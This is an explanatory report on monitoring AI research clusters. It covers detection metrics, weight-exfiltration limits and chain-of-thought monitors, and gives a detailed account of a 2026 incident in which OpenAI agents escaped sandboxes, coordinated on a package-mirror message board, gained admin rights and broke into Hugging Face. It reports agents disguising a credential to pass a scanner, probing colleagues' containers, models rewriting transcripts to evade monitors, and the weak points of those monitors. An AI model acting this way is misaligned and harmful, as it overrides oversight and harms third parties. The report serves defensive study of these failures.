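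Even with an honest list of serious intrusions, the choice of summary matters. In this invented example, two teams each detect five intrusions.

| | Detection times in minutes | Mean | Median | Detected within 60 minutes | Detected within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40, 45, 50, 55, 90 | 56 | 50 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| South | 5, 10, 20, 70, 400 | 101 | 20 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

North has the lower mean because South took 400 minutes to find one intrusion. Without that case, South's mean would be about 26 minutes. Although South has the lower median, that figure would be the same if its slowest detection had taken a month.

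Which team prevents more harm depends on the intruder. If every intruder needs an hour to reach their goal and the team can stop them as soon as it detects them, North prevents four of the five and South three. If they need only half an hour, North prevents none and South still prevents three. The result would be the same with hour-long intrusions if containment took another 30 minutes, because a team stops an intruder in time only if:

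time to detect + time from detection to containment < attacker's time to reach the goal

A team worried about several kinds of intruder should therefore set a different deadline for each. But with only five cases, one intrusion changes the share by 20 percentage points, so a manager shouldn't read much into the difference between four out of five and three out of five.

### Coverage and planted tests

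Real incidents are too rare to be a team's only measure, and the team can measure only the ones it finds. Coverage, the share of relevant activity that a monitor examines, can be measured without an incident. If the scheduler started 10,000 agent runs yesterday and a monitor reviewed 500 of the transcripts, coverage was 5%. The total has to come from the scheduler or another independent source, because the monitor's own log omits runs that never reached it. Mandiant similarly advises organisations to check regularly that critical systems are producing the telemetry they expect.

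Low coverage matters most when an intrusion leaves few traces. If the evidence appears in k transcripts and a monitor reviews a random share c of all transcripts, the probability that it reviews at least one of the k is 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ. At 5% coverage, an intrusion confined to one transcript has a 5% chance of review, while one that spreads over 20 has a 64% chance. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, because a monitor can review a transcript and miss the evidence.

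A team can plant test intrusions to find out whether its monitors detect intrusions in the activity they examine. Mandiant recommends that red teams, specialists who imitate attackers, measure how long defenders take to detect and respond to realistic techniques. The organisers know exactly how many intrusions they planted and when each began, information that is usually missing from real data. The detection rate is the share of planted intrusions that are detected.

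Measurements of detection time must include the tests that defenders miss. If a red team plants ten intrusions and the defenders detect seven of them, after 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 60 minutes, the median of those seven is 15 minutes. If the three missed tests are ranked as longer than the rest, the median of all ten is 30 minutes. The full set has no mean because the missed tests have no detection time.

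A small number of tests also can't show that a monitor is very reliable. If defenders detect all 20 planted intrusions, they could still be missing up to about 14% of similar ones, at the 95% confidence level. The results don't carry over to techniques the red team never tried. On-duty staff should not know when a test will happen, since people watch more carefully when they expect one. On an AI cluster, the tests could include runs in which an agent leaves the scope of its task, because the detection rate for simulated theft is a poor guide to how often defenders would catch a model that already has permission to be there.

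Security teams also need to read a detection rate alongside the number of false alarms. A monitor that raised an alert for every run would detect every planted test, but the engineers would soon stop reading its alerts. In the ExtraHop survey, 30% of respondents said that alert fatigue had caused them to miss an intrusion at first.

### Timing an attack by AI agents

AI agents make it harder to choose the deadline for detection. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attacker's agent inside an Argentine healthcare organisation that changed tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had obtained five credential hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to use or decode. Someone alerted to the blocked attempt would have had 17 minutes to acknowledge the alert,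 diagnose it and cut off the agent, whereas the hypothetical engineer at the start of this section took 40 minutes to open the alert.

CrowdStrike, whose breakout times helped establish the measure, is now moving away from it. Columbus lists six possible replacements, including "agent revocation time" and times for separate stages of an attack, and finds no agreement on which to use. Breakout time was always poorly suited to a developer's own agents, because they start inside the network and may do harm without moving to another machine.

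Revocation time, if it means the time needed to withdraw an agent's access, would suit a research cluster better. A developer can measure it without waiting for an incident by timing how long staff take to stop a harmless run and cancel its credentials.

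## Model weights as a target: access logs and outbound traffic, 2024 to 2025

Before agents themselves became a security problem, developers monitored their research clusters mainly to stop people from stealing model weights. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's classifiers or usage monitoring, and the developer can't take the copy back. The thief also avoids paying for training, which is most of the cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

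Weights are also easier to guard than most research secrets, such as a model's design, which an engineer can memorize. The largest models already took up terabytes in 2024, and few people need to read all of a model's weights directly.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by the attackers a system could probably resist. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table covers monitoring and limits on outgoing data.

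| Level and attacker | Logging | Anomaly detection | Insiders | Limit on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1: amateurs | Account and time of each access to the weights | Reports of suspicious log-ins | Basic security training | None |
| SL2: opportunistic professionals | All sensitive interactions, in storage that allows no edits; copies of the weights | Checks on critical security settings | Outside the threat model | None |
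| SL3: criminal syndicates, insiders | Every authorised copy of the full weights | Automated alerts for changes in traffic; manual review of samples | Background checks; screening every six months for staff with sensitive access | For one type of interface, about 1% of the weights' size a year |
| SL4: most state operations | Hardware that prevents changes to the logs | An alert for any communication outside known uses | Screening like that for US nuclear-weapons staff | About 5% a year over all connections, set in hardware |
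| SL5: top-priority state operations | As SL4 | As SL4 | Nobody works with the system alone | 50 GB a month from an isolated network |

"Sensitive interactions" include reading the weights, using code that can read them, and changing files that affect the system's security. For a one-terabyte model, 5% a year is 50 GB, so the SL4 limit on network traffic remains the tighter one at SL5. The monthly allowance at SL5 also covers drives and paper documents.

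RAND offered its security levels (SL1 to SL5) as benchmarks, not as a complete standard, and considered SL5 unachievable in 2024. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some said that weights can't be secure unless a developer limits access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered very useful with little loss of productivity and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

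### Records that reveal a theft

Stealing weights over a network normally requires gaining access to them, decrypting them, copying them and sending them out, and different systems record these steps.

The identity service logs new access grants. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-party system in which an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Security staff can look for a grant with no matching request, or a request that doesn't fit the employee's work.

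A key management service can log each use of a decryption key. Encrypted weights are useless without the key, so this log helps an investigator separate harmless file reads from those that exposed a usable model. The log won't reveal an intruder who takes the weights from the memory of a server that has already decrypted them. For this reason, RAND's recommendations for SL4 include confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to keep data secret even while a program is working on it.

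The storage system logs reads and copies of checkpoints. Training jobs save and reload checkpoints constantly, so moving a terabyte between two machines inside the cluster is normal. A read that matches no job in the scheduler's log is more suspicious. At SL3 and above, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. Staff can compare the approved copies with those they find on the network.

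Network equipment at the edge of the cluster can record outbound volume by destination. Staff need totals over days or weeks as well as alerts on single connections, because an anomaly may be visible only in the total. For the same reason, RAND recommends adding up each user's queries to a model across sessions, and all users' queries over the same period.

RAND also suggests planting a decoy, known as a honeypot, in the form of a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use. Any read of that file triggers an alert, with few false alarms. However, RAND notes that many experts believe honeypots are ineffective.

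### How long it takes to copy a checkpoint

The size of the weights gives defenders time, because copying S bits through a connection that carries at most B bits per second takes at least S/B seconds. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) expresses the same limit as a volume: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use.

A one-terabyte checkpoint contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it at 10 Gbit/s takes 800 seconds. The table gives the time at this and slower rates, and the time if the thief first compresses the file to a sixteenth of its size. The last row uses an example from RAND's SL3 measures.

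| Outbound limit | Full checkpoint | Compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 83 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 18 years |

To prevent the theft of a complete copy, the security team must detect and contain the copying within S/B seconds of its start. In the previous section's invented intrusion, the first alert came after 2.5 hours and containment after 26. If the intruder had begun copying immediately at 100 Mbit/s, the alert would have come before the copy was complete, but containment would have come almost four hours too late. Even at 10 Mbit/s, a team that took 14 days to notice the intrusion, Mandiant's median for 2025, would be too late. An intruder usually needs time to find the weights first, which gives the team longer.

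A slower connection also gives monitors more chances to notice the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed probability p of detection each day, so a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 10%, someone copying the full checkpoint at 10 Mbit/s has about a 38% chance of finishing undetected, compared with 94% for the compressed file. The fixed probability is a simplification, but the example shows how much protection depends on file size.

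### Where the bound fails

Compression reduces the amount of data a thief has to transfer. Brown and colleagues report that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which could cut the time for a theft from months to days. They measured the 16-fold figure on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading developers' models. For larger models, their evidence is mainly how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and they did not show that a leading model would still work well after 100-fold compression. RAND had already advised developers to assume that weights can be compressed at least tenfold and remain useful. Given the 16-fold result, developers should probably allow for more than tenfold compression.

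B must be the total across all routes out of the cluster. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts having this quota. One account would need 83 years to copy a terabyte, but all 50 together would need only 20 months, or two months if the useful size is a tenth of the actual size. Compromising 50 accounts without anyone noticing would be hard, but the calculation shows why a limit for each account needs an overall limit too.

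A network limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so RAND bans digital devices near the weights at SL4. It also fails if a copy already exists outside the protected area. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

An intruder who can run the model on the developer's machines may not need to copy the weights. They can use the model immediately and send out only its answers, which may be a few kilobytes of text. The outbound volume then looks normal, and the evidence is in the scheduler's log and the record of requests to the model.

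### What developers and later proposals added

Anthropic introduced its limits on outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 new security controls, which also included central logging, automated alerts and honeypots. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them eventually until it would be very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. Building the limits had already forced the company to find out how data left its systems, which improved detection.

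These protections covered some employees but excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Two-party approval still makes theft harder for them, but they are best placed to steal a model, and their reads look legitimate in an access log.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, proposes a stricter limit. The entire research network would be disconnected from outside networks, and the weights would be kept in smaller enclaves within it, with a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth. Any larger transfer would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, a substantial drawback for a developer that needs more than one data centre.

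Servers that answer customers can't be disconnected in this way, so other proposals focus on what they send. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends limiting all outbound channels and matching every outgoing message to an incoming request. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the model's answers. Text compresses better than weights, so the developer could then set a tighter limit on outbound data without affecting users.

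*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a monitor that accumulates evidence across responses. The monitor detected a simple attacker in every test, typically within fifteen responses, and raised no false alarms in the matching harmless traffic. Results against a better-informed attacker were weaker and depended on the model. The tests used replayed responses, so they don't show how the monitor would perform on a developer's live traffic.

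### An insider at Google

The material Linwei Ding stole from Google was small enough to stay under any outbound traffic limit designed for model weights. Google hired him in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Justice Department's summary of the indictment, he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 in a later indictment. A jury heard evidence that he had taken more than two thousand pages and found him guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

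Prosecutors first indicted him in March 2024, so at most about 22 months passed between the first upload and its discovery. He uploaded about three files a day over that year, a thousand in total, which was too few to stand out by volume. The destination may not have looked suspicious either, because it was Google's own cloud service. To detect the uploads, a monitor would have needed to record which account received the files and whether it belonged to the company.

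Limits on the volume of outbound data offer little protection for research know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the five security levels to this know-how, notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass some of it on.

### A human thief and a trusted job

These measures were designed mainly to stop human thieves. Background checks, integrity tests and warnings about prosecution may deter an employee but are useless against a model. RAND's rules for suspicious queries are likewise written for cases where someone outside is attacking or misusing the model.

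They also largely trusted the research jobs themselves. RAND did restrict researchers' code at SL3 if it could read the weights, and noted that much existing software for debugging and studying models would break its rules. But the restriction was meant to stop a researcher, or someone using a researcher's account, from copying the weights. Jobs that never touched the weights received much less attention.

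By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues were treating misaligned models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a distinct kind of insider threat. They argued that defences against state attackers would also help against these models, and left model-specific measures for a later version. Their draft places experiments run by AI models in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. An agent in such an environment could break into another company's server without reading any checkpoint, and its commands might amount to a few kilobytes of outbound traffic.

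## Reading the reasoning of internal coding agents, 2025 to spring 2026

A network monitor can easily miss an agent that sends out only a few kilobytes, but the agent's transcript contains its commands and often the model's reasons for running them. Researchers first read these transcripts to study models and find faults in tests. During 2025 and early 2026, developers began to use them as security records too, starting with the coding agents their own employees used.

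*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the main reason for reading agents' reasoning. Models that cheat, manipulate data or follow instructions planted by an attacker often say so in their reasoning, so a monitor that reads it might catch more than a monitor that sees only actions. By June 2026, Google DeepMind was treating its agents as potential insider threats. Its prototype monitor had reviewed about a million coding tasks, according to a Spanish-language comparison of three developers by Diario TI (2026). Most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or overeagerness rather than hostile intent.

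### How a second model reviews a transcript

The developer writes a list of behaviours to look for. OpenAI's list in August 2026 included deception, cheating, data theft, getting around safeguards, sabotage and destructive actions. A second model reads the agent's transcript and scores it against the list. Transcripts with high scores go through further checks and finally to a person.

Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to speed up a slow program. The agent can't open a folder it needs, so it uses a colleague's password that it found in a configuration file. The file server logs a normal read by a valid account, but in the transcript the agent wrote that it lacked permission and would try the colleague's password. The monitor scores the transcript 8 out of 10 for bypassing an access restriction. This is above the threshold of 7, so another model checks for common false alarms, such as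 the colleague having shared the password for this job. A researcher reads the transcripts that this check doesn't rule out.

Engineers call this offline or asynchronous monitoring because the agent keeps working without waiting for the result. Like any review after the fact, it works best when staff can undo the damage or use what they find to prevent a worse incident.

### Anthropic's monitors in April 2026

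Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes in detail a system for monitoring Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding but only a small group of customers could use. Two monitors covered most internal users' traffic. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older and less capable model.

The output monitor read the model's reasoning and actions without the prompt. It covered all output with reasoning from the most common agent programs, and 5% of other such output that showed signs of tool use. The full monitor also read the prompt. It covered:

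- everything the output monitor flagged
- 25% of the exchanges in which a common agent program took an action
- 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use
- an extra 0.02% of all traffic

The output monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read and the full monitor 1%. A filter then discarded 95% of the full monitor's flags and summarised the most worrying of the rest. At these rates, the full monitor would flag 10,000 of a million exchanges, and 500 flags would remain after filtering. That is ten times the roughly 50 runs that researchers read each week.

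Anthropic tested the filter by hiding five transcripts from an internal red-team exercise in a day's traffic, and the filter surfaced four. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. In real use, the filter dropped two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. A monitor had flagged both, but the filter probably prioritised more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

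The system did find several of the most serious actions that Mythos Preview took inside the company, along with some previously unnoticed dishonesty. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, and was clearly dishonest or transferred data without permission in fewer than 0.0002%. The first rate could still mean just under 100 cases per million outputs, and these rates include only the cases that the monitors caught.

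Anthropic had reviewed the model for 24 hours before deploying it more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* emphasises that the worst behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. This is a good argument for monitoring. However, Diario TI reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in October 2026 that Anthropic's human review lagged by days. Researchers who found something strange reported it on Slack, where staff decided how much effort to spend on it. Anthropic had not measured how well those investigations worked.

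### Testing the monitors

The table shows how often the full monitor flagged various test cases. Anthropic first used a version that gave its verdict immediately, then one that reasoned before answering. Both versions could read the agent's chain of thought.

| Test | Immediate verdict | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack strategies of medium effort, by a METR tester | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| The tester's best strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
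| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, where the agent completed a secret task | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, a test set for monitors | 90% | 87% |
| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

Reasoning improved most of the results, but the monitor also flagged three times as much ordinary traffic. Both versions did badly when a harmful action came between two long harmless stretches. Anthropic considers that test less realistic because in practice the monitor examines a long transcript many times.

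The tester's best strategy defeated both versions almost completely. Anthropic accepts that it relies partly on "security by obscurity", meaning its models lacking information about where the monitoring is weak. When it asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses, the model's guesses did not include them. This is some reassurance, but a later model might learn about them from its training data, so Anthropic removed the details from the public document.

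Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors another chance to catch it. If a model attacks with the same probability at each of n opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 37% when n is large. At that maximum, the model never attacks in another 37% of cases, so about 58% of the cases with any attack have only one. That share rises if the model attacks more rarely. The argument therefore works for a model that misbehaves often, but not for one that does so once or twice a year.

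Outside testers also found that monitoring could cover less than a developer intended. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 and found that an error had left calls to subagents (agents started by another agent) unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the error within 24 hours. According to Diario TI, METR and Redwood Research, which studies ways to control AI systems, found that about 10% of the OpenAI Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The two groups also found ways to delay or disable the monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

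### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for some time when it gave staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. This was the model that broke out of its sandbox to post a benchmark result on GitHub. In another case OpenAI described, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them from the servers running the evaluation. A security scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

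OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added the monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. After a pause, the user reviews the session and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were all low severity. In one case, the model explored other running containers without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it could on a machine, but the command timed out.

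OpenAI published no detection rate for this test, and it based the safeguards partly on the same incidents. The severity grades also seem to depend on the outcome. A security team that saw a person trying to enter colleagues' containers would probably treat the attempt as more than minor, even if it failed. OpenAI restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

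### Does reasoning text help a monitor?

The most direct way to answer this is to give monitors different parts of the same run. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or all messages. It tests whether a monitor can tell that something added to the prompt, such as a hint, caused the model's success:

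score = min(share of successes the monitor attributes to the hint / minimum share the hint caused, 1)

If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts without the hint and 80% with it, at least three quarters of its successes with the hint are due to the hint. If the monitor attributes 60% of those successes to the hint, the score is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

A monitor that always attributed the answer to the hint would receive the maximum score of 1. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses tests by Guan and colleagues that check whether the reasoning reveals an outside influence, the steps needed for a task, or a property of the final answer. Some of these tests avoid rewarding a monitor that flags everything by taking the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of real cases detected) and specificity (the share of harmless cases correctly passed). Such a monitor has a specificity of zero, so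 it scores zero.

Anthropic's results from SHADE-Arena allow a rougher comparison. In this test, an agent receives an ordinary task along with secret instructions to do something harmful. The monitor that reasoned first detected 94% of attempts when the agent wrote no reasoning and 97% when it did. The earlier monitor detected 89% and 94%, respectively. The improvement may not come entirely from the extra text, because an agent that can reason may also act differently.

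In SHADE-Arena, reasoning alone was often enough for Anthropic's output monitor to flag a model. The monitor flagged 96% of chains of thought chosen for their stealthiness, and 97% after researchers had removed direct discussion of the secret task, so it didn't seem to depend on that discussion. It caught only 72% of artificial examples. In some of the cases it missed, the model had considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

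METR found the opposite effect in a real incident involving Claude Mythos 5, a later model. Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it had access to the chain of thought and about 50% when it didn't. Diario TI suggests that reasoning that justifies an action can mislead the monitor.

These results are compatible. The SHADE-Arena agents had secret instructions to do harm, which could easily show in their reasoning. A model that has wrongly concluded that its action is permitted will write a sincere but misleading explanation, as Claude did when it mistook real systems for a simulation. The METR result comes from a single incident, but the difference is large enough that developers should probably also run a monitor that sees only the actions, and investigate if either monitor raises an alert. This would produce more false alarms.

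### Disagreement over relying on it

The case for reading a model's reasoning is strongest when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its thoughts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that monitoring could remain useful for such tasks even if models came to think aloud less readily. But its evidence does not show how much models have revealed their reasoning so far because the task required it, and how much because they tend to. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) directly challenges the argument, as its title indicates.

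Some harmful behaviour may also need little written reasoning. A model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities only has to give wrong answers. These look harmless, so the monitor needs evidence of why the model gave them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) identifies reasoning that is illegible, encoded or never written down as a main cause of failure.

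Anthropic says that reading a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to detect harmful intent, because models often leave out unflattering information. It claims only that if Mythos Preview's reasoning doesn't mention a subject, the model probably isn't doing complicated step-by-step thinking about it. In one test, the model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests that the original wording contained no hidden code, at least in mathematics. But meaningless filler, such as a sequence of numbers, also improved the model's performance slightly, so it can do some thinking that leaves no readable trace.

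Training may make the recorded reasoning less reliable. Because of a technical error, the software that calculated rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes covered computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected two earlier models. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how the model reasons. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the error significantly lowers confidence in the reasoning as evidence of intent.

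Some evidence hints that models can learn to conceal more. In SHADE-Arena runs with long reasoning, Mythos Preview completed the secret task undetected 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic also asked the model to rewrite transcripts of cheating so that Anthropic's training monitor would be less likely to notice the cheating. After one attempt, the monitor still detected every kind of cheating often enough to report a severe issue. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 edits, about 40% of the cheats were no longer detected that often. Anthropic considers the 50-edit test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. The result is a reason to continue avoiding such training, which could teach models to evade the monitor.

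According to Diario TI, OpenAI has since acknowledged that models such as GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, have more control over what their reasoning reveals. OpenAI still reads the reasoning, but as one of four layers in its later monitoring system. This seems a sensible compromise, because a plan to misbehave that is stated openly in the reasoning is strong evidence of misbehaviour, even though an innocent explanation is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

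### Evaluations and training runs

Anthropic's offline system covered only a minority of the agents working in sandboxes, and excluded reinforcement learning and most evaluations.

Training had a separate monitor, designed mainly to find cheating. In tests, it detected about 90% of known cheats often enough to report a severe issue. One of those it missed was an attempt to misuse a tool, which it classified as inefficiency. Anthropic warned in April that this monitor might not reliably catch the dangerous actions seen in internal use if they were rare during training.

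Developers understandably monitored coding agents first, because these agents worked on real code and could reach real internal systems, while a sandbox was supposed to keep training and evaluation runs away from both. But this left those runs with less monitoring if the sandbox failed. Both companies acknowledged this gap after the incidents of July 2026. Anthropic wrote that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had stored all its reinforcement-learning transcripts and most of its evaluation transcripts, so investigators could still search them later. According to Diario TI, however, the monitors had sampled only 0.2% of the traffic that contained Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

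## The OpenAI agents' intrusions of April to July 2026: what was recorded and when it was noticed

Between April and July 2026, OpenAI agents in training and test runs misused the research cluster's package mirror, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The cluster's logs recorded much of this as it happened. At the time, OpenAI was mainly monitoring its coding agents.

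OpenAI's incident report includes a table of about 70 events, timed to the minute in UTC. Only five are actions by staff or by a monitoring tool. The report mentions two other occasions when people noticed something, on 26 May and 27 June, but gives no time of day for either.

| Time (UTC) | What left a record | Who noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | An agent stored a file on the package mirror | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
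| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents reached the internet through the mirror | An internal team, at about the same time | Nothing reported |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | To let the run continue |
| 5 July, 19:50 | The mirror had failed under the agents' traffic | Staff restoring the service | To rebuild the mirror; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reached the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI | Nothing |
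| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent ran a command on a Hugging Face server | Hugging Face, by 13 July | To cut off the intruder |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Agents made unusual calls to identity services | A monitoring tool | To stop the runs, from 17:37 |

### Notes left on the package mirror

The mirror ran Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog. The file of 20 April is the first that OpenAI knows an agent stored there. It may have been harmless. OpenAI doesn't describe its contents, and its account of the incident starts on 8 May, when an agent couldn't open the Google Drive links it needed for a spreadsheet task. The agent tried to reach the internet through the mirror, failed, and accidentally left a file behind.

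On 12 May, an agent that needed a protein database file left a note on the mirror asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for the mirror that also let them write files, so the mirror's log recorded each note as a permitted request from a valid account.

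A monitor might still have detected agents writing to the mirror, a service they were meant to read from. An alert on every write would have produced few false alarms if ordinary workloads rarely wrote to the mirror, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they did.

By the evening of 26 May, agents had used the mirror to reach the internet. In a separate experiment, agents that could read web pages through OpenAI's cache found six Hugging Face tokens that users had exposed online. At 20:04, one agent used a token to write a file to a Hugging Face repository, and the cache logged the request. OpenAI has found no connection between this episode and the July intrusion, but more than six weeks before that intrusion, its logs contained evidence that its agents were using other people's credentials at Hugging Face.

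At about the time of the first internet access, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw internet access that the rules didn't allow. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whether it told anyone. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed.

### The scan of 27 June and the outage of 4 July

At 20:15 on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test obtained administrator rights on the mirror, and in the next half hour they created two administrator accounts. OpenAI reports no alert about these accounts, although new administrators on a shared service are rare and it is simple to write a rule that detects them.

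The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan that looks for open services on many machines. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the mirror as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. Scanning is normal in a test of hacking skills, and the staff may have thought that the agents could do little harm inside the cluster. But the staff had already found that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages and moving through a service they had no instructions to attack, which were the two most important findings. The staff seem to have missed the administrator accounts. By 29 June, the agents were running their own code on the mirror.

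Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made the mirror unavailable. A monitoring system raised an alert on 5 July. While restoring the service, staff saw unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50. This time they found an unauthorised administrator account and several changes to the mirror's configuration. They took the mirror offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

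The first full security response therefore began when a service failed. If the agents had sent less traffic, the mirror might have kept working, and perhaps nobody would have looked at it that weekend.

A rebuilt mirror came online at 01:16 on 6 July, without the shared credential. At 12:56, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI told JFrog about the vulnerability that had given administrator rights and allowed cybersecurity tests to resume on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild. Staff had repaired the flaw they knew about, but the people who decided to restart the tests didn't yet understand that agents in separate runs had been working together.

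### Eleven days without an alert at OpenAI

OpenAI reports no alert between 8 July and 19 July, although the agents left more evidence in the first few days of that period than in the previous two months. On 9 July, for example, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through the mirror. Blocked attempts are easy to log, and one from a run that should be offline deserves immediate review.

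The agents set up a new message board on the evening of 8 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study by METR and Redwood Research staff, found that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the board's first three hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

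On 10 July, an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it had found in a public dataset. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned confidential configuration data to an agent, and 26 minutes later Hugging Face's own credentials were on the message board. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

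Limits on outgoing data, which developers had introduced to protect model weights, were of little use here. One of the largest transfers was incoming. On 12 July, an agent downloaded a private 731 MB file into OpenAI's cluster through the mirror, a service built to bring in large files.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, the agents' activity fell sharply when many of them stopped at the same moment, including all those that had been coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know which or why. Nobody had decided to stop the agents, because nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the runs with an intrusion.

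### Detection and reconstruction at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from everyday noise in its security telemetry, and that several such signs together revealed the compromise. Its security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July. The last agent action the team recovered was at 14:14 that day, 46 hours after the first command on the company's servers and about 58 hours after the first leak of configuration data.

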